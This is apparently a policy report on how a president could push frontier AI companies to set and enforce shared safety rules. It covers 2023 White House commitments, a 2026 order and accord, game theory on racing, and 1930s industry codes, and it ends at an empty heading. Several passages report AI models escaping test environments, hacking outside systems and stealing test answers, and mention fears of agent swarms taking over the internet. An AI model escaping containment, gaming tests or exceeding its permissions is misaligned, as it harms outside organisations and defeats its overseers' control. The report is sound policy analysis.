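# Presidential Deadlines for AI Industry Self-Governance: Legal Powers, Antitrust Limits and Peer Enforcement

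## What would it mean for a president to give AI companies a deadline to govern themselves?

An industry governs itself when its companies write rules for their own conduct and apply them without a statute requiring it. A president who wanted the AI industry to do this quickly could call in the frontier AI companies, which develop models at or near the highest level of capability and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The president would give them a deadline to agree on a shared set of safety rules and a way to hold each other to it. No president had issued such an order by December 2026, though some of its elements already existed.

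The arrangement has five parts. The summons is the president's call to named companies to negotiate, and the president's choice of companies determines who the agreement covers. The deadline is the date by which they must finish. The self-governance framework is the written set of safety rules they must agree on among themselves. Peer enforcement means that the other companies in the agreement, or a body they jointly control, detect, judge and punish breaches. The backstop is whatever the government will do if the companies miss the deadline or later break the framework.

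If a president sets a deadline without a backstop, it is only a request. Even if companies sign a framework, each one will be the only one checking whether it keeps its own promises unless there is peer enforcement.

### The legal instruments

The deadline's force depends on its legal form. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. It can bind private companies directly, and courts enforce it. An agency rule ranks below a statute. Congress gives an agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, power over a subject, and the agency writes the detailed requirements, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Companies must also obey valid rules, but a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the power Congress granted.

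An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to impose duties on a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can revoke it. The June 2026 order (Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government review of advanced models before release) set a deadline for officials rather than companies. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House announced in August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start to use it.

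A voluntary commitment is a public promise. When seven AI companies made such promises to the White House in 2023, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the announcement had no terms on enforcement or compliance. The promises could still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has in the past treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as one. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is the same kind of promise. It is a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

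A presidential deadline would mix these forms. The president would issue an executive order, companies would comply by making a voluntary commitment, and the threat behind the deadline would be a rule or a statute. The form affects antitrust risk as well as enforcement. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that companies obeying a binding legal mandate are plainly not conspiring with one another, whereas rivals who agree among themselves to hold back products may be. Felstead therefore calls a statute the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

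### Why companies that want caution still race

AI companies may need a deadline from the president even if their leaders want more caution. Each company could start tomorrow, but what it expects the others to do holds it back.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down to do more safety work and racing ahead. The payoffs below are fictitious and account for profit, market position and the damage a serious accident would do. Higher numbers are better for the company.

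| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by slowing. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July. A prisoner's dilemma is one kind of collective action problem. Amanda Askell and her co-authors, in a paper that Felstead quotes, describe a collective action problem as a situation where everyone would gain from cooperating but each believes it is in their interest to defect.

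Appeals to conscience do not change these numbers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

That explanation fits a slightly different game better. Suppose being the only racer is worth 2 rather than 4, because the executives think a dangerous model would hurt the winner too. Now A prefers to slow if B slows (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0), so A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If A puts that probability at *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. A slows only when *p* is above one half. That threshold is harder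 to reach with more rivals. Suppose slowing is the better choice only when every rival slows, and A gives each of four rivals an independent 80 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all four slow is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 percent, which is below one half, so A races.

A deadline set by an outside party could help a lot in this second game. All the companies would move on the same day, so none would have to go first, and each would know that its rivals face the same terms. That would raise *p*, possibly by enough to make slowing the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deadline achieves nothing by itself, because A does better by racing even when it is certain that B will slow. Someone would have to change the payoffs, with inspections good enough to catch a company that races and a penalty larger than its gain from racing.

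The best evidence from inside the industry points both ways on which game the companies are in. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states an expectation that Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, which fits the second game. But the essay also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption for anyone designing a deadline, because inspection and penalties built for it would also work in the second game, while a deadline without them would work only in the second game.

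### Who asked for coordination in 2026

Anthropic's essay was the first explicit call by a frontier company for a globally coordinated way to pause. Its subject was recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, said this had not happened yet, but reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May. They wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but did not announce one. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, although training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The rules for starting and lifting the pause, and the choice of who adjudicates, would have to be settled in advance.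 They wrote that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was ahead.

OpenAI took a different position that same week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a report in which the company argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. If OpenAI means this literally, it opposes self-governance as a permanent arrangement, with or without a deadline.

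On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signers Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), which is the same problem the payoff table shows. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical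 and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later with a third party's support.

The request had become firmer by September 12, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He argued this because AI was speeding up its own development and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. The essay proposes three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this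 step immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, parts of which he called "legally challenging" without government support. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make a model safe and letting a third party confirm it, not as halting training.

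Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right," according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, a Yahoo News report. Within nine hours, all four of the biggest labs had supported a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Agreement alone commits a company to little, but Altman also promised that OpenAI, too, would admit embedded evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

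The week after, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. This concern also applies to a deadline order. Leading companies gain from rules that preserve their lead, so a framework they write for themselves may be strict where strictness hurts the companies behind them.

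### The objection that China will not slow down

Trump answered the September calls by saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The more substantial objection comes from American labs and policymakers, who fear that a one-sided slowdown would let Chinese developers take the lead. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were already closing the gap when Axios described the dilemma in July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's plan as an extremely complex process of arms control, in a section headed "Why the AI race can't slow down".

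No American president can summon Chinese companies. If those companies race whatever happens, American companies that slow down together collectively receive the payoff of 0 in the table.

Amodei's reply is that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", as he put it in September, gives up relatively little strategic advantage and may improve safety a great deal. But he accepts the premise of the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So the most prominent advocate of a slower pace and his opponents disagree mainly about how much of the American lead is worth giving up.

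The strength of the objection also depends on what the companies agree to do. It is strong against a coordinated slowdown, meaning an agreement among rivals to delay or pause training or release. Anthropic's own condition that labs in several countries take part would rule out a purely American slowdown. The objection is much weaker against common tests and mutual inspection, because these take little time unless a model fails. If a model fails a test it must pass before release, the release is delayed and the objection applies again, but the developer then has to argue for releasing a model that it knows to be dangerous.

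### The deadline order

Nobody appears to have proposed all five parts together, with a president setting the date and the companies policing one another, though the parts have been proposed separately. The most developed scheme for coordination among the companies, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, gives a president no role. Under their proposal, testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers are notified and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is understood and agreed safety thresholds are met. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey is little evidence of whether a lab would pause while its rivals carried on.

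The rest of this report uses a hypothetical order, called the deadline order, to examine what a president could add. It has the following terms.

| Part | Term of the deadline order | Nearest real counterpart by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | The president names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | The same six companies signed the White House accord |
| Deadline | 90 days to reach agreement | The June 2026 order set a date for officials |
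| Framework | Common tests for dangerous capabilities, and conditions a model must meet before release | The accord's one page on controls and audits |
| Peer enforcement | The companies inspect one another and impose agreed penalties for breaches | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to outside evaluators, not to rivals |
| Backstop | The president will seek binding rules | The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations |

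Even on paper, the order has weaknesses. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so tests and release conditions written for model developers don't fit it well. The six companies could also meet the deadline by submitting a page of generalities at the last minute, unless the order specifies who decides whether a framework is good enough. And a single holdout could make the talks fail. If the backstop then applies to all six, the cautious companies are penalized for the reckless one's refusal, and any company that dislikes the draft has an easy way to block it.

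The word "seek" also matters, because a president cannot enact a statute. He can ask Congress for one or tell an agency to use its existing powers. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observed that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may change beyond recognition in that time. A company that believes this may not be very afraid of missing the 90-day deadline.

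Some of the six may want the backstop. In that June essay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block the release of dangerous models, modeled on aviation regulation. Anthropic could therefore get the law it has been lobbying for if the deadline were missed, though the same law would threaten a company content with present arrangements. To get all six to bargain seriously, a president would need a backstop that each of them liked less than a strict framework.

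## What have presidents obtained from AI companies so far?

Between July 2023 and December 2026, the White House took up safety with the leading AI companies three times. Joe Biden's administration collected promises from them in 2023. Donald Trump signed an order on model reviews in June 2026 and an accord with six companies that September. The important details of each document are whom it bound, what they had to do, by what date, and what would happen to a company that failed.

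### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. Of the six companies that later signed the White House accord, only xAI is not on this list.

All sixteen companies made essentially the same eight promises. They would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and with one another. They would protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights has the model. They would reward outsiders who report weaknesses, mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them, and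 publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two promises, to research risks to society and to use AI on society's greatest challenges, are so broad that it is hard to see how a company could break them.

The July version covered only future models that were more powerful overall than any then released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company had no duties for a dangerous model slightly weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold for the new signers to each company's own most advanced model, so a company well behind the leaders also took on duties whenever it surpassed its own best model. Neither version had a completion date. The companies agreed to start immediately and continue until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

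The promises also carried no penalty for breaking them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described them as non-binding when they came out. The White House fact sheet for the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented the promises as steps to take now while the government "moves urgently on regulatory action". The prospect of regulation gave companies little reason to comply, because it was coming whether or not they kept their word.

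In October 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. It applied mainly to federal agencies but also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but left the companies' voluntary promises in place.

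### Whether the companies kept their word

The White House created no mechanism to check whether companies kept their promises. Two years later, outside researchers did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for public documents available by December 31, 2024, first by hand and then with an AI search tool to catch what they had missed. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement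 came from ambiguous wording in the promises.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 4. The table below gives the results for the companies that later signed the 2026 accord.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Red-teaming | Sharing information | Protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
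| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 75% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | did not sign | | | |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 53% | 17% or 23% |

The average for protecting weights has two values because the paper contradicts itself about Palantir's score. In the abstract and the list of zero scores, Palantir gets zero and the average is 17 percent, but in the detailed results it gets full marks and the average is 23 percent. On either figure, this promise had the weakest record. At least ten of the 16 companies published no evidence of any of the three things it called for: security practices for weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights.

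A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights. Only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to reveal its security measures. Wang and colleagues concede this, but they point out that for every indicator at least one company had published something, so the need for secrecy cannot explain all of the missing disclosures. Some of the low scores also reflect a poorly targeted promise, since several signers largely do not develop models and have few weights to protect.

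Other features of the scoring make the companies' record look better than it is. Watermarking scored 92 percent, the highest of the eight promises, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls to about 47 percent. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway.

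As this last example suggests, the largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how much companies would have done without a promise to the White House. The study measures only what they had done by the end of 2024. Companies in the first round averaged 69 percent and those in the second round 45 percent, but the researchers guess that the early signers' business already fitted the promises better. The same caution applies to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that four of the leading developers founded in July 2023 to work on safety. Its six members took the top six places, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for everyone else. Membership may have helped, since the association publishes technical guidance meant partly to make compliance easier. But the members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents.

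The record on information sharing matters most for any scheme in which rivals police each other. Nine of the 16 companies showed that they shared non-public safety information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal testing body, examine their models directly. So some rivals were already exchanging information about risks in 2024, though this falls far short of judging a competitor and punishing it.

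Wang and colleagues therefore made three recommendations for the next set of commitments. The commitments should specify what counts as keeping them. They should differ by type of company, so that a chipmaker and a model developer don't make the same promises. They should also let the public check whether companies have kept them, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

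### The order of June 2026

Trump's first move on frontier safety was an order signed in June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the White House cancelled a signing in May and that Trump then signed the order on June 2 without a livestream or public ceremony. Most of the order concerns the government's own affairs, including a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, stronger defenses for federal agencies and more hiring of people with AI skills. The part that concerns the companies is a voluntary framework for reviewing what the order calls "covered frontier models" before release.

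Under that framework a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. It can also decline. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement, so no company needs the government's permission to release a model, whether or not it took part and whatever the reviewers found. (A bill in the Senate would make reviews mandatory.)

Thirty days is long enough to deter a company from joining the review if its rivals skip it, because they can release models while it waits. If every developer takes part, each release is delayed by about the same amount and no company falls behind. Each company therefore faces the coordination problem described earlier, and the order gives it no new reason to expect the others to volunteer.

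The order gave federal agencies 60 days, until August 1, to produce the framework, and the White House says they finished on time. This is poor evidence that a presidential deadline would work on companies, because officials answer to the president and can lose their jobs for missing a deadline. The quality of the agencies' work is also hard to judge while the text is secret.

Secrecy weakens the one penalty a voluntary promise might carry, a deception case by the Federal Trade Commission, because a company can hardly have deceived the public with terms the public never saw. Outsiders also cannot tell which companies have joined, what they agreed to hand over, or whether a model was released before its review was finished. The 2023 promises, though vague, were public and were eventually scored.

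### The text of the White House accord

The third episode began as a closed-door lunch on September 29, 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump then led the executives out to the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. He was under pressure to act. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed hacking by their AI agents, midterm elections were five weeks away, and 73 percent of respondents in a poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

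The document has one page of terms and one of signatures. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed, but only the companies have duties under the document.

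Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the text at length, sets out four layers of control and audit that each company must put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers want, during both training and deployment. They must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
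2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The document's most specific language is about hacking. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects this language to recent disclosures by three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

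The board committee addresses a different problem, which is that executives can ignore safety warnings. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is harder for executives to suppress a warning if the people who run the controls report to a committee of directors. This works only if the directors are willing to overrule management, which is difficult to require in a one-page agreement.

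The layers resemble the way banks and other large companies control financial risk. One weakness is that the internal team and the external auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company records every connection its models make to the internet and intends to read the record once a month. An auditor who finds that somebody does so can truthfully report that the control works, even though a model could do a great deal of damage between readings. Financial auditors avoid this problem because they check a company's books against accounting standards that the company did not write. The September text supplies no such standards, though the signers agreed to meet regularly and develop some.

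The auditor's findings also go to the company's own board, and none of the terms quoted in the reports obliges the company to publish the findings or share them with the other signers or the government. The same fault made the 2023 promises hard to check. Like those promises, the accord also treats different kinds of companies alike, applying the same four layers to Nvidia as to companies that train frontier models. It is more precise than the 2023 promises, however, because a company either has an external auditor or does not.

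Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Constitutions usually establish who may judge a violation, but the accord does not. It says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the companies pledge to carry out the steps regardless. This wording allows for later legislation but hardly threatens it, since it sets no date and no condition that would prompt it. Mascellino also notes that Trump had pushed back against calls for new AI safety rules and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

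The companies' ties to the president make a threat even less believable. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. A donation does not prove that a president would go easy on the donor's company. But a backstop works by making companies expect severe consequences if they fail, and these companies had little reason to expect them.

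### What the accord had produced by December

Trump promised two things that were not in the agreement's text. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that he would soon name somebody to oversee the agreement, after consulting the industry, and that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". A Reuters report in The Straits Times was more tentative about the committee, saying that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. It also said that the new official would lead White House policy on AI generally.

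Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced an overseer of sorts, a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

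This is probably not the promised committee. All six of these people hold government office, and their tasks in Xinhua's account are to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's contacts with companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, not to police the accord. The task force also has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine a company or compel it to open its records. Ferguson brings some enforcement power to the task force because his own agency can investigate companies, but the accord gives him no role.

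The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the task force's leaders met representatives of the six companies on December 3 and set some. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes these as the accord's first firm deadlines.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
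| Establish minimum standards for controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Hold board reviews | January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, places both the control standards and the board reviews in January. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives the exact day for the standards in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which reports a White House statement.

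These dates are the closest any president has come to the deadline order. They apply to companies, unlike the 60 days in the June 2026 order, and they came out of a meeting that the government convened. They differ from a presidential ultimatum because the companies helped choose them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the task force's chairs and the company leaders "agreed" on deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord". Companies also face no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal notes.

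Six companies had until December 31, 93 days after the signing, to form a team and hire an auditor. They faced no threat, and each could do both tasks alone. The deadline order would give them about the same time, 90 days, to agree on a whole framework and on how to enforce it against one another. A threat might speed them up, but a 90-day framework would probably still have to be short or borrow heavily from rules the companies already have.

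Each company must hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so it can choose the auditor, and possibly settle what the auditor will examine, before there is a written definition of a good control. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article whose headline describes a "giant loophole" in the deal, raised a related worry by asking who audits the AI auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do the job. Her worry is still reasonable, because the accord requires the auditor to be independent but none of the reported terms adds a qualification, so a company could shop around for a lenient evaluator.

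By December 6, the accord had produced a task force, a meeting and a timetable. None of the dates had arrived, so no company could have missed one. Some of the steps may require little change from the companies because, as Associated Press observed, several were things they already did or had already promised. For instance, all five accord signers in the 2023 study had published evidence of red-teaming by outsiders by the end of 2024. An internal team with real power looks like a bigger change. Of those five, only Google had shown that it empowered its trust and safety team, although such a team deals mostly with misuse by customers and is not quite what the accord describes.

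### Sacks, the signers and Wheeler

Opinions of the accord differ mainly on whether a company's acceptance of responsibility is an achievement in itself. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, thought it was. He said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu described him as treating this as mission accomplished. Huang made a commercial version of the argument, saying that trust and innovation do not conflict because "safety is how trust is earned". If customers will not buy from a company they distrust, each company has a selfish reason to maintain its controls, and the government does not need to provide one.

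Outside the administration, the accord's defenders valued its flexibility. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that the path toward a self-regulation standard was in many ways a positive step, but that other questions about frontier AI remained unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation against the latitude that innovation needs, and that innovation includes better methods for making models safe. That is a fair point about fixed rules, since a statute that prescribed the best safety test of 2024 would have companies running an obsolete test today.

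Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord's flexibility leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text supports his objection, since the company designs the controls, decides what they are for, picks the auditor and receives the audit. Narayanan's case for latitude doesn't answer this objection, because a government could let companies choose their methods and still set the result that those methods must achieve.

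Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that anybody should put so much faith in self-policing just after the hacking incidents, since the consequences of such failures will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms. The race is relevant to the prisoner's dilemma because a company can have all four layers, pass every audit and still race. The accord does not change what the company gains by getting ahead or loses by falling behind. Trust, the subject of Huang's argument, could change those payoffs, but only if customers can tell a safe developer from a careless one, and audits reported only to the board do not help them do that.

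Amodei, who signed the accord, was closer to Wheeler's position than to Sacks's because he did not claim that the problem was solved. He said that "we can win safely" if the companies and the president did this right, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But he called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

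The minimum standards due in January could resolve much of Wheeler's objection if they set a threshold that an auditor can apply to every company alike, such as how quickly a developer must detect a model that has left its test environment. Companies could then no longer decide for themselves what "operating as intended" means. His criticism will still apply if the standards merely repeat that controls should be robust.

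### Which parts of a deadline order each episode had

Measured against the five parts of the deadline order, the three episodes compare as follows.

| Part | 2023 commitments | June 2026 order | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summons | Yes: the White House assembled named companies in rounds | No: any developer of a covered model may volunteer | Yes: six named companies |
| Deadline | No | For agencies only | Not at signing; dates for the companies followed on December 3 |
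| Self-governance framework | In part: eight promises, many of them vague | No: federal agencies wrote the framework, and the White House withheld it | In part: four layers, with minimum standards still to come |
| Peer enforcement | No: companies agreed to share information about risks | No: the government does the reviewing | No: auditors report to each company's own board |
| Backstop | Weak: regulation was on its way regardless of compliance | No: the order rules out licensing | Weak: possible codification "over time" |

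The accord comes closest, and after December 3 it has the beginnings of the first three parts, but it has no one to act when a company fails to comply. If one of the six companies has no auditor on January 1, the other five have no agreed way to investigate or punish it, and the task force has no power to do so. The president could criticize the company in public or use a power outside the accord, as the administration did when it used export controls against Anthropic. But he has not told the companies that he would, so they cannot take it into account when deciding how seriously to treat the deadline.

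## What happened when presidents set deadlines for other industries?

Presidents have demanded that other industries govern themselves, and have sometimes backed the demand with a real threat. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt's administration had industries write codes that federal courts would enforce. In 1996 and 1997 Bill Clinton asked television companies, clothing makers and commercial websites to write their own rules. The four cases differ in how long the companies had, what they risked by failing, and who checked on them afterward.

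### Roosevelt's industry codes

The National Industrial Recovery Act became law on June 16, 1933. Section 3, reproduced in DocsTeach's *National Industrial Recovery Act*, let a trade association propose a "code of fair competition" for its industry, which the president could approve. He could also impose a code on his own initiative. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later summary of the Act, courts could order companies to obey a code, and breaking one was a federal crime. An industry that did nothing therefore risked having to follow a code it had not written, which was a stronger threat than any in the deadline order.

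The Act set no deadline for industries to submit codes. Its only time limit applied to the program itself, which would expire after two years. In the summer of 1933, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which ran the program, sought quick results by offering employers a temporary blanket agreement on wages and hours. Employers who signed could display an emblem called the Blue Eagle, and the government urged consumers to buy only where they saw it. This gave shopkeepers an immediate reason to sign, but customers could not tell from the emblem whether a shop was paying the agreed wages.

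The NRA soon had hundreds of codes. The encyclopedia article *National Industrial Recovery Act 1933-1935* describes the philosophy behind them, in which industry committees would promote their members' interests and discipline them, with the government's help. The committees that policed the codes, called code authorities, were a national form of peer enforcement. But many codes also tried to control prices, and the Act exempted conduct under the codes from antitrust law. Companies will quickly write rules that let them stop undercutting one another, so the number of codes is poor evidence that the public gained.

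The program ended after prosecutors charged a small family poultry business in New York City with violating the live poultry code. On May 27, 1935, 20 days before the Act was due to expire, a unanimous Supreme Court sided with the family in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (Teaching American History, 1935). *Supreme Court Strikes Down NIRA in ALA Schechter Poultry Corp* (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2018) gives two reasons for the ruling. Congress had handed its own lawmaking power to the president with almost no instructions on what a code should contain. It had also exceeded its power over interstate commerce, since the family slaughtered and sold its chickens locally.

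A voluntary AI framework would avoid both problems because it would not be law and breaking it would not be a crime. That protection would disappear if a president tried to impose the six companies' framework on a seventh that had not signed it. The president would then need a statute that said much more than the 1933 Act did about what the rules were for.

### Television ratings

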